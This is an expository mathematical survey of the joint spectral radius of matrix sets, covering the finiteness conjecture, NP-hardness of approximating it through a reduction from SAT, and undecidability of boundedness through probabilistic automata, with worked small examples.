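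Such values of α seem to be rare. Theys showed in his 2005 thesis that simple alternation is best for every α from 4/5 to 1, and Hare and colleagues conjectured that every rational share is best on an interval of α. Gao (2025), in *Lyapunov Maximizing Measures for Balanced Pairs of Matrices*, extended this work to a broad class of 2×2 pairs, including those used in the earlier counterexamples he cites. For every pair in this class, the fastest growth comes from one evenly spread arrangement of the modes, which repeats if and only if the share is rational.

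The conjecture fails partly because time moves in steps. In a two-dimensional system that may switch at any instant, a worst-case trajectory stays on the unit circle of a Barabanov norm. Because it moves continuously, it must either approach a fixed point or return to a point it has already visited, and in both cases there is a periodic switching signal that does not drive the state to zero. A state that moves in jumps can go around the circle forever without landing on the same point twice. Bochi and Morris extend the continuous-time result to three dimensions, using a theorem about curves on a sphere, and cite earlier work by Morris showing that it fails in every dimension from four up. In discrete time, the conjecture fails in every dimension from two up.

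### Rational matrices

The strict question takes rational matrices as inputs, so the decidability argument needs the finiteness property only for finite sets of rational matrices. The explicit counterexample does not refute the property for these sets. Hare and colleagues suspect that its α is irrational, but the sequence that defines α converges slightly too slowly for the known theorems to prove it. Even if α were rational, dividing the matrices by ρ might introduce irrational entries.

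In *On the Finiteness Property for Rational Matrices*, Jungers and Blondel prove that all finite sets of nonnegative rational matrices have the finiteness property if and only if all pairs of matrices whose entries are all 0 or 1 have it. The same equivalence holds between finite sets of rational matrices of any sign and pairs of matrices whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1.

The reduction first multiplies all the matrices by a common denominator, which makes their entries integers. This multiplies every growth rate by the same factor, so the same products still grow fastest. An integer matrix can then be read as a map showing how many roads lead from one place to another. Jungers and Blondel make as many copies of each place as the largest entry and replace an entry such as 3 with roads from three separate copies. This makes every entry 0 or 1 without changing ρ.

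The last step is to replace the m matrices with two. One of the new matrices moves the state along a row of positions. The other applies the original matrix that corresponds to the state's current position and moves the state back. The new system can therefore reproduce any single step of the old one in m steps, and its joint spectral radius is the m-th root of the old one. The new matrices are much larger. For example, three 2×2 matrices with whole-number entries up to 5 become two 50×50 matrices.

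Jungers and Blondel verified the finiteness property for all 120 pairs of different 2×2 matrices with entries 0 and 1. One of these pairs is M2 and Z = [0 1; 0 0]. Since Z² = 0, using Z twice in a row makes the product zero, so a signal that grows must separate the uses of Z by runs of M2. The product of k copies of M2 and one Z has spectral radius k and takes k + 1 steps, so its growth rate per step is k^(1/(k+1)). This is 1.316 for k = 3, 1.320 for k = 4 and 1.308 for k = 5. The best pattern therefore uses M2 four times and Z once, and ρ is the fifth root of 4. Here only the whole number k can vary, whereas in the family M1 and αM2 the scale α can be tuned until the best share of steps for each matrix is irrational.

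In numerical experiments with 0/1 matrices, Jungers and Blondel always found a best repeating pattern, and it was always very short. They conjecture that all pairs of 0/1 matrices have the finiteness property. *A note on the Joint Spectral Radius* (2015) reports a proof for pairs of 2×2 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1 and extends the conjecture to pairs of matrices of any size with these entries.

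For larger matrices there are proofs only for special families. If a set contains the transpose of each of its matrices, some product AᵀA attains ρ, by the same argument as for the running pair. Kong, Sun and Wang (2025), in *Open Dynamical Systems with a Moving Hole*, prove the property for families of arbitrarily large 0/1 matrices used to count strings that avoid a forbidden word, where the word may change from position to position. The smallest family consists of the nine 3×3 matrices with eight ones and a single zero. Its joint spectral radius is 1 + √3, or about 2.732, and a matrix with the zero on the diagonal attains it by itself. These families have a special structure, so the proofs provide little evidence about 0/1 pairs in general.

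In random tests, too, short products usually give the highest growth rate. Vladimirov (2024), in *Joint Spectral Radius and Forbidden Products*, generated a billion pairs of real 2×2 matrices with normally distributed entries and compared all products of up to eight factors. A single matrix gave the highest rate in 70% of the pairs, a product of two in 24% and a product of three in 4%. The test could not detect a better product with more than eight factors, and it is still unknown whether a random set of matrices has the finiteness property with probability one. Vladimirov also proved that the pattern AABABABB is never the sole best choice for real 2×2 matrices, because at least one of ABABABAB, AABBAABB and AABABBAB always does at least as well.

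Proving that a candidate product is best also requires a matching upper bound, which an extremal norm provides. *On Pairs of Spectrum Maximizing Products with Distinct Factor Multiplicities* (Kozyakin, 2024) gives an example with two 2×2 matrices A and B whose cubes are both the identity. Used alone, each matrix returns the state to its starting point every three steps, but repeating either BAA or BBA produces growth at the same rate. Kozyakin proves that this rate is ρ by constructing a norm whose unit circle is a polygon with twelve corners. A proof of this kind also works when ρ is exactly 1. In that case, the two-sided search with a fixed norm could go on forever if it looked only for products with spectral radius above 1.

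### Why no fixed list of inequalities can test stability

A single matrix can be tested for stability with a fixed list of polynomial inequalities. For instance, a 2×2 matrix is stable exactly when its determinant is below 1 and the absolute value of its trace is below 1 plus the determinant. Victor Kozyakin proved in 1990 that switched systems have no such test. He worked with desynchronized systems, whose components update at different times. *Algebraic Unsolvability of Problem of Absolute Stability of Desynchronized Systems Revisited* (2013) states the theorem for the set of exponentially stable systems, the set of stable systems and every set between them. None of these sets is semialgebraic, meaning that no finite combination of polynomial equations and inequalities in the matrix entries describes it.

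A one-parameter family of pairs of 2×2 matrices shows how this can happen. The first mode rotates the plane by an angle θ and shrinks it by a factor r, slightly below 1. The second mode is b·[0 0; 1 0], with b slightly above 1. It multiplies the first coordinate by b, moves it to the second position and discards the old second coordinate. Applying the first mode k times and then the second mode once to a state on the second axis returns it to that axis, with its length multiplied by b·r^k·|sin kθ|. This factor can exceed 1 only if the k rotations bring the state almost exactly onto the first axis.

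Let s = tan(θ/2), r = 1 − s⁴ and b = 1 + s²/4, so that every matrix entry is a ratio of polynomials in s. If θ is 90°/n for a whole number n of at least 3, then n turns make a right angle. The factor is then above 1 (for n = 3 it is 1.002), so the system is unstable. If θ is 180°/(2n + 1), the turns always miss the first axis by at least θ/2. The factor is then at most b·cos(θ/2), which is below 1, so the system is stable. The system therefore alternates between unstable and stable at 30°, 25.7°, 22.5°, 20°, 18° and so on, without end as θ approaches zero. Whether s satisfies a finite list of polynomial inequalities can change only finitely often as s varies, so no such list can correctly determine stability for the whole family.

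So no fixed product length is enough for all pairs of 2×2 matrices. In this example, when θ is 90°/n, no pattern shorter than n + 1 steps grows. Kozyakin's theorem rules out a formula of fixed size, but it does not make the strict question undecidable, because an algorithm such as the two-sided search can evaluate more and more polynomials until it reaches an answer.

### Is the strict question decidable?

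Blondel and Tsitsiklis left this question open in 2000, and Jungers and Blondel later wrote that no algorithm for it was known. In May 2025, the key result Kong and colleagues cited on nonnegative rational matrices was still the equivalence with 0/1 pairs, not a proof for either class. The strict question therefore appears to have been open then. No later solution has come to light, though a very recent one is possible.

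A proof that all finite sets of rational matrices have the finiteness property would show that the strict question is decidable, because the two-sided search would then be a correct algorithm. So if the strict question is undecidable, some finite set of rational matrices with ρ = 1 must lack the property. Finding one such set would show only that the two-sided search fails on that input. It would not prove undecidability, because another algorithm might still succeed on every input.

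## Why approximating the joint spectral radius is NP-hard

The two-sided search can approximate ρ as closely as anyone likes, but the number of products it forms doubles with every extra step. Tsitsiklis and Blondel (1997), in *The Lyapunov Exponent and Joint Spectral Radius of Pairs of Matrices*, began by asking whether the strict question, whether ρ is below 1, is decidable. They did not settle that, but they proved that no algorithm can approximate ρ both quickly and accurately for every pair of matrices, unless P = NP. (The paper also shows that no algorithm at all can approximate the average growth under random switching or the slowest growth that a controller can achieve.)

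### The theorem

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can take any two matrices with ρ above zero and any rational number ε > 0, and return a number within a relative error ε of ρ. Polynomial time here means polynomial in the bit sizes of the matrices and of ε. The theorem holds even if every matrix entry is 0 or 1.

Asking for k correct decimal digits adds only about 3.3k bits to the input. The theorem therefore rules out, unless P = NP, any method whose running time is polynomial in the matrix size and the number of digits. Such a method does exist for a single matrix A. It repeatedly halves an interval containing ρ(A) by testing whether A/r is stable, where r is the interval's midpoint.

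The theorem leaves out ρ = 0, which is an easy case. Jungers shows that a set of d×d matrices has ρ = 0 exactly when every product of d of them is zero. One can test this for a pair A0 and A1 by starting with X equal to the identity and replacing X with A0ᵀXA0 + A1ᵀXA1 d times. The result is the sum of PᵀP over all 2^d products P, which is zero only if every P is zero. This avoids listing the products, but the sum gives only a rough estimate of its largest term, on which ρ depends.

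The condition "unless P = NP" is still necessary. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Researchers have regarded proving this as a warm-up to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). Five days after the proofs were released, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) still treated P versus NP as unsolved.

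### Turning clauses into graphs

The proof is a reduction from SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. An instance of SAT has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses. A clause is a list of variables or their negations joined by "or", such as "x1 or not x3". The question is whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause.

Tsitsiklis and Blondel turn such an instance into two directed graphs, G0 and G1, with the same nodes but different edges. Each graph gives a 0-1 matrix whose entry in row i and column j is 1 if an edge leads from node j to node i. We can picture the state of the switched system as tokens on the nodes. A step in mode 0 moves every token along the edges of G0, and a step in mode 1 does the same with G1. A token splits into one copy for each edge leaving its node, or disappears if there are none.

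There are four kinds of node:

- At the start node s, a token splits into m tokens, one for each clause.
- A token at node (i, j) represents clause i, still unsatisfied, just before variable xj receives its value.
- A token at node (0, j) represents a clause that is already satisfied once xj has its value.
- A token at node (i, n+1) represents a clause that is still unsatisfied after all variables have their values. No edge leaves this node.

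Together these make (n+1)(m+1) nodes, so the matrices are small enough for a computer to write down in polynomial time.

Mode 0 stands for "false" and mode 1 for "true". If the chosen value of xj satisfies clause i, the token at (i, j) moves to (0, j), and otherwise it moves to (i, j+1). For example, if clause i contains xj without a negation, the edge to (0, j) is in G1 and the edge to (i, j+1) is in G0. If xj does not occur in the clause, both graphs contain the edge to (i, j+1). In either mode, tokens of satisfied clauses move along (0, j), (0, j+1) and so on to (0, n), and then back to s.

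### Why a switching signal is a truth assignment

A round trip from s takes n + 2 steps: one to leave s, one for each of the n variables, and one to return. The mode doesn't matter in the first and last steps. The modes in the n steps between them define a truth assignment. All tokens that left s together reach the same variable at the same step, so a single mode gives that variable the same value for every clause. Only the tokens of satisfied clauses return to s. One cycle therefore multiplies the number of tokens at s by the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies.

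For example, two variables and the clauses "x1" and "not x2" give 9×9 matrices and a cycle of four steps. Satisfying both clauses requires mode 1 in the second step and mode 0 in the third. Repeating the pattern 1, 1, 0, 0 does this and doubles the number of tokens every four steps, a growth rate of 2^(1/4) ≈ 1.189 per step. Either mode alone satisfies only one clause per cycle and has spectral radius 1.

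The smallest interesting case has one variable x and two clauses, which gives six nodes and a cycle of three steps. If the clauses are "x" and "not x", the edges are:

| From | Mode 0 (x is false) | Mode 1 (x is true) |
|---|---|---|
| s | to (1, 1) and (2, 1) | to (1, 1) and (2, 1) |
| (1, 1), for "x" | to (1, 2), a dead end | to (0, 1) |
| (2, 1), for "not x" | to (0, 1) | to (2, 2), a dead end |
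| (0, 1) | to s | to s |

With the nodes in the order s, (1, 1), (2, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), the matrices are

A0 = [0 0 0 1 0 0; 1 0 0 0 0 0; 1 0 0 0 0 0; 0 0 1 0 0 0; 0 1 0 0 0 0; 0 0 0 0 0 0],

A1 = [0 0 0 1 0 0; 1 0 0 0 0 0; 1 0 0 0 0 0; 0 1 0 0 0 0; 0 0 0 0 0 0; 0 0 1 0 0 0].

A token at s splits in two, but only one returns, whichever mode acts in the second step, so the number of tokens at s never grows and ρ = 1. If both clauses are "x" instead, using mode 1 in the second step brings both tokens back, so the number at s doubles every three steps and ρ = 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26.

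### The gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable

If some assignment satisfies all m clauses, repeating it multiplies the number of tokens at s by m in every cycle. The product of the n + 2 matrices then has m as an eigenvalue, so ρ is at least m^(1/(n+2)).

If no assignment satisfies all the clauses, every cycle multiplies the tokens at s by at most m − 1. To bound ρ, we start with a single token on any node. Every node except s has at most one edge leaving it in each graph, so the token either disappears or reaches s without splitting. At most t/(n+2) cycles can be completed in t steps, and an unfinished cycle at the end multiplies the tokens by at most m. The total is therefore at most m·(m−1)^(t/(n+2)). This total is the sum of one column of the matrix product, and the largest column sum is a norm, so the same bound holds for N(t). The t-th root of m tends to 1 as t grows, so ρ is at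 most (m−1)^(1/(n+2)).

The published proof has a small gap here, because its claim that every product of n + 2 matrices has row sums of at most m − 1 can fail when there are two or more variables. For example, with the clauses "x2" and "not x2", one product of four matrices has a row sum of 2, because tokens that start at different points of the cycle can end up on the same node. Following the tokens through s, as above, closes the gap without changing the theorem.

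The same count gives the exact value of ρ. If k is the largest number of clauses that a single assignment can satisfy, then ρ = k^(1/(n+2)). So computing ρ for these matrices amounts to solving MAX-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible.

An algorithm that approximates ρ closely enough to distinguish m^(1/(n+2)) from (m−1)^(1/(n+2)) decides whether the clauses can all be satisfied. The ratio of these two numbers exceeds 1 by at least 1/(m(n+2)), because the logarithm of m/(m−1) is at least 1/m. A relative error of ε = 1/(3m(n+2)) is therefore small enough. Writing down this ε takes about log(3m(n+2)) bits, so a polynomial-time approximation algorithm in the sense of the theorem would solve SAT in polynomial time.

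### How much accuracy is too much

For 50 variables and 200 clauses, the matrices are 10,251×10,251. If all the clauses can be satisfied, ρ is 200^(1/52) = 1.10726, and if not, it is at most 199^(1/52) = 1.10716. These two values differ by about one part in 10,000.

Because the gap shrinks so slowly, the proof shows more than the original theorem states. Since 1/ε is 3m(n+2), which is polynomial in the size of the SAT instance, the proof also rules out algorithms that run in time polynomial in the matrix size and 1/ε, unless P = NP. Such an algorithm could take a hundred times longer for each additional decimal digit, as it would if its running time grew like 1/ε². Blondel and Nesterov (2003) state the result in this stronger form in *Fast and Precise Approximations of the Joint Spectral Radius*.

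The proof does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for a fixed accuracy, such as 1%. A reviewer of the 1997 paper thought that it might be possible to prove hardness for some sufficiently small fixed ε, and Tsitsiklis and Blondel replied that such a proof would have to build on results about how hard it is to approximate MAX-SAT. The graphs above cannot provide such a proof, because taking the (n+2)-th root shrinks even large differences in k to almost nothing.

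Reversing every value in a truth assignment satisfies every clause that the original left unsatisfied, so one of the two assignments satisfies at least half the clauses. Hence k lies between m/2 and m, and the largest possible ρ is only 2^(1/(n+2)) times the smallest. With 50 variables and 200 clauses, ρ is between 1.0926 and 1.1073, so a guess of 1.1 is within 1% without any computation. In general, a guess in the middle of the range is accurate enough once n is above roughly 0.35/ε. For smaller n, the number of assignments is at most a constant that depends on ε, so an algorithm can try them all. The constant may be huge (about 2^33 for 1%), but it does not grow with the number of clauses.

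This covers only the matrices from the reduction. For all finite sets of matrices, Blondel and Nesterov gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for each fixed ε, though the exponent grows in proportion to 1/ε. The reviewer's stronger theorem is therefore false unless P = NP.

### Deciding stability

The same matrices show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a switched system is stable. We multiply both matrices by a rational number c for which c·m^(1/(n+2)) is above 1 and c·(m−1)^(1/(n+2)) is below 1. If some assignment satisfies all the clauses, the scaled system has a joint spectral radius above 1 and is unstable. If none does, the joint spectral radius is below 1 and the system is stable. Bisection finds a suitable c quickly because the allowed interval has a relative width of at least 1/(m(n+2)). A polynomial-time test for stability would therefore decide SAT in polynomial time.

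In the six-node case, c = 0.9 works. The clauses "x" and "not x" then give ρ = 0.9, and two copies of "x" give ρ = 1.134. For 50 variables and 200 clauses, c = 0.9032 works, and ρ is either at most 0.99998 or at least 1.00007.

Tsitsiklis and Blondel use a different argument. If a fast stability test existed, it could be used to approximate ρ quickly by bisection, which would contradict their theorem. They add that Leonid Gurvits had proved the same result with another reduction but had not published it.

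None of the scaled pairs has ρ exactly equal to 1, so the two-sided search ends on all of them. The hardness therefore does not come from the boundary case ρ = 1, which leaves the decidability of the strict question open. It also applies to all three questions about the value 1, because they differ only when ρ = 1. But ρ does get closer to 1 as the formulas grow, and this must happen in every proof of this kind unless P = NP. If ρ were guaranteed to stay at least 1% away from 1, an approximation of fixed accuracy would be enough to decide stability, and the algorithm of Blondel and Nesterov would compute one in polynomial time.

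### The correction for 0-1 matrices

The 1997 paper claimed that deciding stability is NP-hard even for matrices with entries 0 and 1. Tsitsiklis and Blondel (1997) withdrew this claim later that year in *Lyapunov Exponents of Pairs of Matrices, a Correction*. The corrected result is that the problem is NP-hard even when all nonzero entries are equal, as they are after multiplication by c. Gurvits had already given a polynomial-time algorithm for 0-1 matrices in a 1996 technical report. The theorem on approximating ρ still holds for 0-1 matrices.

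Jungers, Protasov and Blondel (2018), in *Efficient algorithms for deciding the type of growth of products of integer matrices*, explain why deciding stability is easy for matrices with nonnegative integer entries. A product of such matrices is either zero or has an entry of at least 1, so ρ is either 0 or at least 1, and the system is stable only if all sufficiently long products are zero. A standard graph search can test this by looking for a cycle in the graph that contains every edge from every mode. If there is a cycle, some switching signal can carry a token around it forever, and ρ is at least 1. If there is no cycle, every token eventually reaches a dead end, and ρ = 0.

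For these matrices, Jungers and colleagues can also distinguish ρ = 1 from ρ > 1 in polynomial time. They show that ρ is above 1 exactly when some switching signal turns one token into at least two at the node where it started. With 0-1 matrices, this means two tokens leave a node, take different routes under the same signal and return at the same time. An algorithm can find such routes by tracking both tokens on a graph whose nodes are pairs of the original nodes. For d×d matrices, this takes at most about d^5 operations.

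When applied to the matrices built from a SAT instance, this test determines whether some assignment satisfies at least two clauses, which is easy to decide by checking every pair of clauses. Deciding whether some assignment satisfies all m clauses is hard, and it requires comparing ρ with m^(1/(n+2)) instead of with 1. Multiplying the matrices by c turns this into a comparison with 1, which is why the decision becomes hard once the common entry need not be 1.

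### Continuous time and systems of a fixed size

In continuous time, the state obeys dx/dt = Ax while the mode with matrix A is active, and the system can switch at any instant. Gurvits and Olshevsky, in *On the NP-Hardness of Checking Matrix Polytope Stability and Continuous-Time Switching Stability*, prove that deciding stability under arbitrary switching is also NP-hard here. Their proof lets the number of modes grow with the dimension d, at least as fast as a fixed power of d whose exponent can be any positive number. The problem remains hard even if no mode increases the Euclidean length of the state.

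Gurvits and Olshevsky start their reduction from the problem of finding the largest clique in a network, the largest group of nodes in which every two are linked. If the nodes have nonnegative weights p that sum to 1, and M is the 0-1 matrix of links, then the largest possible value of pᵀMp is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest clique. They construct one mode for each node so that a blend of the modes with weights p is unstable exactly when a slightly adjusted and rescaled version of pᵀMp equals 1. Very fast switching can approximate any blend, so an unstable blend makes the switched system unstable. The converse does not hold in general, but it does for their modes.

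In discrete time, the problem is hard even with only two modes, both nonnegative matrices whose column sums are at most 1. This can be shown by changing the token graphs so that s sends each clause a token of weight 1/m instead of 1. The total weight then never increases, and all of it returns to s only if the assignment satisfies every clause. So ρ is 1 if the clauses can all be satisfied and below 1 otherwise. Gurvits and Olshevsky note that the continuous-time version of this restricted problem is easy, so it is unclear whether the discrete-time proof can be adapted to continuous time.

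They also stress that their theorem has no consequences for a problem of fixed size, such as three 8×8 matrices. The discrete-time theorem has the same limitation, because its matrices have (n+1)(m+1) rows and so grow with the formula. In his 2009 monograph, Jungers wrote that he knew of no practical problem that had remained unsolved because ρ was too hard to compute.

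## Why boundedness and the non-strict stability test are undecidable

No algorithm can decide, for every finite set of rational matrices, whether ρ is at most 1, and none can decide whether the set is product-bounded. Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved both results in 2000, even for sets of two matrices. Their proof reduces an undecidable problem about probabilistic automata to a question about matrix products.

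### Probabilistic automata

A probabilistic finite automaton has finitely many states and reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter σ has a stochastic matrix P(σ), meaning that its entries are nonnegative and every row sums to 1. The entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j when the automaton reads σ. A vector π gives the probability of starting in each state, and a 0-1 vector η marks the accepting states. If P(w) is the product of the matrices for the letters of a word w, in order, the automaton accepts w with probability

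f(w) = πᵀ P(w) η.

The emptiness problem is to decide, given an automaton and a threshold λ between 0 and 1, whether the set of words with f(w) > λ is empty. It can be read as a planning problem for someone who cannot observe the state and must choose all their actions in advance. The problem is then to decide whether any sequence of actions ends in a good state with probability above λ. Each sequence is easy to check, but there are infinitely many of them.

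Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that the emptiness problem for probabilistic finite automata is undecidable. Blondel and Tsitsiklis relied on this result but complained that they could not find a complete published proof. The version they cited, in a 1971 book by Azaria Paz, depends on lemmas scattered throughout the book. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) traces this history and gives three complete proofs. The shortest takes about three pages and starts from Post's correspondence problem, in which a sequence of word pairs must give the same text on both sides.

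### From matching words to probabilities

Suppose that all the words consist of the digits 0 and 1. For a word u of length |u|, let 0.u be the number between 0 and 1 with these binary digits. A two-state automaton can store a text in the probability p of being in its second state. The matrix

B(u) = [1 − 0.u, 0.u; 1 − 0.u − 2^(−|u|), 0.u + 2^(−|u|)]

changes p to 0.u + p·2^(−|u|), which puts the digits of u in front of the digits of p. Suppose the automaton starts in its first state, so that p = 0, and applies B to the first word of each pair in a sequence. It ends with a probability φ whose digits are the joined first words, with the last pair in front. A second automaton does the same with the second words and ends with a probability ψ. The reversal does no harm, because the automata can read a solution backwards.

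For example, the pairs (1, 10) and (01, 1) have a solution, since 1 followed by 01 and 10 followed by 1 both give 101. But the first pair alone would give a false match, because 0.1 and 0.10 are the same number. Rote avoids this by adding a 1 after every digit, which turns the pairs into (11, 1101) and (0111, 11). The first pair alone now gives φ = 0.75 and ψ = 0.8125 in decimal. Reading the second pair and then the first gives 0.859375 for both.

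The next step is to combine the two automata into one that accepts with the highest probability when φ = ψ. With probability 1/2, the new automaton runs both and accepts if both end in their second state. With probability 1/4, it runs two independent copies of the first and accepts unless both end in their second state, and with the remaining 1/4 it does the same with the second. The total is

φψ/2 + (1 − φ²)/4 + (1 − ψ²)/4 = 1/2 − (φ − ψ)²/4,

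which equals 1/2 if φ = ψ and is smaller otherwise.

The emptiness problem requires a probability strictly above λ, so Rote halves this probability and adds a positive term ε that shrinks geometrically with the length of the word. For each word, the halved probability is a multiple of ε. If it is below 1/4, it is at most 1/4 − ε, so adding ε cannot bring it above 1/4. The resulting automaton has 15 states. With λ = 1/4, it accepts some word exactly when Post's correspondence problem has a solution, so an algorithm for emptiness would also solve Post's problem.

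### The restart matrix

Blondel and Tsitsiklis take the stochastic matrices of an automaton and add one more matrix,

P* = (1/λ) η πᵀ.

We can picture the probabilities as water in tanks, with one tank for each state. A stochastic matrix moves water between the tanks without changing the total. P* empties all the tanks, throws away the water from the non-accepting ones, multiplies the rest by 1/λ and distributes it according to π. If one litre starts out distributed according to π, reading w and then applying P* leaves f(w)/λ litres with the same distribution:

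πᵀ P(w) P* = (f(w)/λ) πᵀ.

(Here the state is a row vector. Transposing every matrix gives the usual form x(t+1) = A x(t) and does not change ρ.)

If f(w) is above λ for some word w, the product P(w)P* has an eigenvalue above 1. The powers of this product grow exponentially, so the set of all products is unbounded and ρ is above 1.

Now suppose that f(w) is at most λ for every word, including the empty one. Blondel and Tsitsiklis use an auxiliary matrix for this case, but direct multiplication also works. For any word w,

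P* P(w) P* = (1/λ²) η (πᵀ P(w) η) πᵀ = (f(w)/λ) P*.

Since f(w)/λ is at most 1, replacing P* P(w) P* with P* never makes an entry of a product smaller. We can repeat this until only one P* is left, with a stochastic matrix or the identity on each side. The result has row sums of at most 1/λ, so every product does too. The set is therefore product-bounded, and ρ is at most 1.

Both problems are therefore undecidable, because an algorithm that could decide either boundedness or whether ρ is at most 1 for these same matrices would solve the emptiness problem.

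The smallest example has two states and one letter. Let P be the 2×2 matrix with all entries 1/2, let state 1 be the start and let state 2 be the accepting state. The automaton accepts every nonempty word with probability 1/2. With λ = 0.4, the restart matrix is P* = [0 0; 2.5 0], and P·P* = [1.25 0; 1.25 0] has eigenvalue 1.25. Applying P and then P* multiplies the total weight by 1.25, so ρ is at least √1.25 ≈ 1.118. In fact ρ equals √1.25, because repeating P adds no growth (P² = P) and two restarts in a row give zero. With λ = 0.6, P* is [0 0; 1.667 0], and P·P* has eigenvalue 0.833. Restarting now reduces the total weight, so the highest growth rate comes from using P forever, which gives ρ = 1.

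### Packing many matrices into two

An automaton with several letters gives a larger set of m matrices, which Blondel and Tsitsiklis reduce to two. The first, A, is block diagonal, with the m matrices as its blocks. The second, T, cyclically shifts the m block positions. Any product of A and T consists of blocks that are either zero or products of the original matrices. Conversely, every product of the original matrices occurs as such a block, because T can move the state to any position before A acts. The pair is therefore product-bounded exactly when the original set is, and its joint spectral radius is above 1 exactly when that of the original set is.

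The shifts take time, so growth is slower. In the one-letter example with λ = 0.4, the pair is

A = [0.5 0.5 0 0; 0.5 0.5 0 0; 0 0 0 0; 0 0 2.5 0],

T = [0 0 1 0; 0 0 0 1; 1 0 0 0; 0 1 0 0].

The best pattern is A, T, A, T, which gives growth by 1.25 every four steps, so ρ falls from 1.118 to 1.057.

### Exactly 1 or slightly above 1

Every stochastic matrix has eigenvalue 1, because its rows sum to 1. Every set built in this way therefore has ρ of at least 1, before and after packing. For the unpacked set, the eigenvalues give an exact formula: ρ is the larger of 1 and the supremum of

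(f(w)/λ)^(1/(|w|+1))

over all words w. To decide whether ρ is at most 1, an algorithm has to tell a value of exactly 1 from one that may be only slightly higher.

The joint spectral radius ρ is exactly 1 if the word pairs have no solution, and it can be only slightly larger if they do. For example, the shortest solution for the pairs (1, 10) and (01, 1) uses two pairs, which makes Rote's bonus ε about 0.0000019. The acceptance probability exceeds 1/4 by this amount, and ρ is 1.0000025.

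A larger gap between acceptance probabilities does not solve this problem. Rote also presents a proof by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton that encodes the steps of a simple computer with two counters. If the computer halts, the automaton accepts some word with probability above 0.99. Otherwise, it accepts every word with probability at most 0.01. With λ = 1/2, some product has an eigenvalue above 1.98 if the computer halts. But if it halts after k steps, the word repeats a record of the computation about 5·4^(k²) times, by Rote's estimate. For k = 5 this is more than 10^15 copies, so the product's growth per step exceeds 1 by less than one part in 10^15.

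No other construction can guarantee a gap of known size. Suppose an algorithm could compute, for each set of matrices, a number δ > 0 such that ρ is either at most 1 or at least 1 + δ. We could then decide whether ρ ≤ 1 by approximating ρ to within δ/3, but that problem is undecidable.

This is also why the proof does not carry over to the strict question, whether ρ is below 1. In the reduction from SAT, the size of the gap is known in advance, so one can scale the matrices to put ρ below 1 in one case and above 1 in the other. Here no algorithm can find a suitable scale. Without scaling, ρ is at least 1 for every set the construction produces, so a program that always answers "no" to the strict question is correct on all of them. Whether the strict question is decidable remains open.

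The non-strict stability test can be undecidable even when the strict test is decidable. Bell, Halava and Hirvensalo (2013), in *Decision Problems for Probabilistic Finite Automata on Bounded Languages*, studied products in which the order of the matrices is fixed and only the number of times each one repeats varies. They proved that no algorithm can decide whether the largest spectral radius of such products is at most 1, but that an algorithm can decide whether it is below 1. Their result does not settle arbitrary switching, where the order is free.

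### What algorithms can still do

Blondel and Tsitsiklis describe ρ as "not computable", and Jungers writes that no algorithm computes it in finite time in general. Both mean that no algorithm can compare ρ with 1 in every case. ρ is still computable in another common sense, because the two-sided search can approximate it to any chosen accuracy. If ρ = 1, the search can report that ρ lies between 0.999999 and 1.000001 and then narrow the interval further, but the interval always contains numbers on both sides of 1.

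Rosenfeld (2022), in *It is undecidable whether the growth rate of a given bilinear system is 1*, uses the undecidability of ρ ≤ 1 to show that ρ = 1 is undecidable too. If an algorithm could test whether ρ = 1, we could decide whether ρ ≤ 1 by running that test and, if ρ ≠ 1, approximating ρ until it was clear which side of 1 it lies on.

But the non-strict question is no harder than the halting problem. Bui (2022), in *Growth of bilinear maps III*, points to the half of the two-sided search that looks for a product with spectral radius above 1. That search stops exactly when ρ is above 1, so a method for deciding whether programs halt would also decide whether ρ is at most 1, and the two problems are equivalent in this sense.

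For any proof format that a computer can check, some product-bounded sets of rational matrices with ρ = 1 have no finite proof of boundedness. If every product-bounded set had one, we could take the sets built from automata and search in parallel for a proof and for a product with spectral radius above 1. One of the searches would always end, so emptiness would be decidable, which it is not. By contrast, the two-sided search finds a proof for every system with ρ below 1.

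Control theorists still cite the theorem as a reason for computing bounds on ρ, as *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates* (2026) does. The theorem justifies giving up on a general method that finds ρ exactly and compares it with 1. But it does not show that an exact test for stability is impossible, because stability requires ρ < 1 and the theorem is about deciding whether ρ ≤ 1.

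### No computable limit on the length of the search

Blondel and Tsitsiklis disproved a stronger version of the finiteness conjecture, called the effective finiteness conjecture. This version adds that for rational matrices an algorithm can compute, from the entries, the length t of a product that attains ρ. Given t, we could form all products of that length and check whether any has spectral radius above 1. If none did, ρ would be at most 1, so this procedure would decide the non-strict question, which their theorem shows is undecidable.

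If an algorithm could compute an upper limit on the length of the shortest product with spectral radius above 1, we could decide whether ρ ≤ 1 by checking all products up to that limit. That question is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists. Even for sets known to have ρ > 1, no computable function of the input size bounds this length. The two-sided search always ends on these sets, but we cannot calculate from the input size how long it might take.

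The stronger conjecture fails even though all the sets built from automata have the ordinary finiteness property. If ρ = 1, any one of the stochastic matrices attains it. If ρ > 1, some word attains the supremum in the formula for ρ, because f(w)/λ is at most 1/λ and the growth rates of very long words therefore cannot stay far above 1. A best repeating pattern thus exists in every case, so the undecidability does not come from fastest-growing signals that never repeat. However, no algorithm can compute a bound on the pattern's length.

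### How small the undecidable cases are

The original proof gave no limit on the size of the two matrices. Blondel and Canterini (2003), in *Undecidable Problems for Probabilistic Automata of Fixed Dimension*, found one by building automata directly from Post's problem. If that problem is undecidable for k pairs of words, emptiness is undecidable for automata with two letters and 6k + 4 states. Seven pairs were then known to be enough, which gives 46 states. They deduced that no algorithm can decide whether the products of two 47×47 matrices with nonnegative rational entries are bounded. They say that this follows easily by adapting the earlier reduction, but do not write out the adaptation. (Applied unchanged, the reduction adds a restart matrix to the two 46×46 matrices and packs all three into a pair of size 138×138.)

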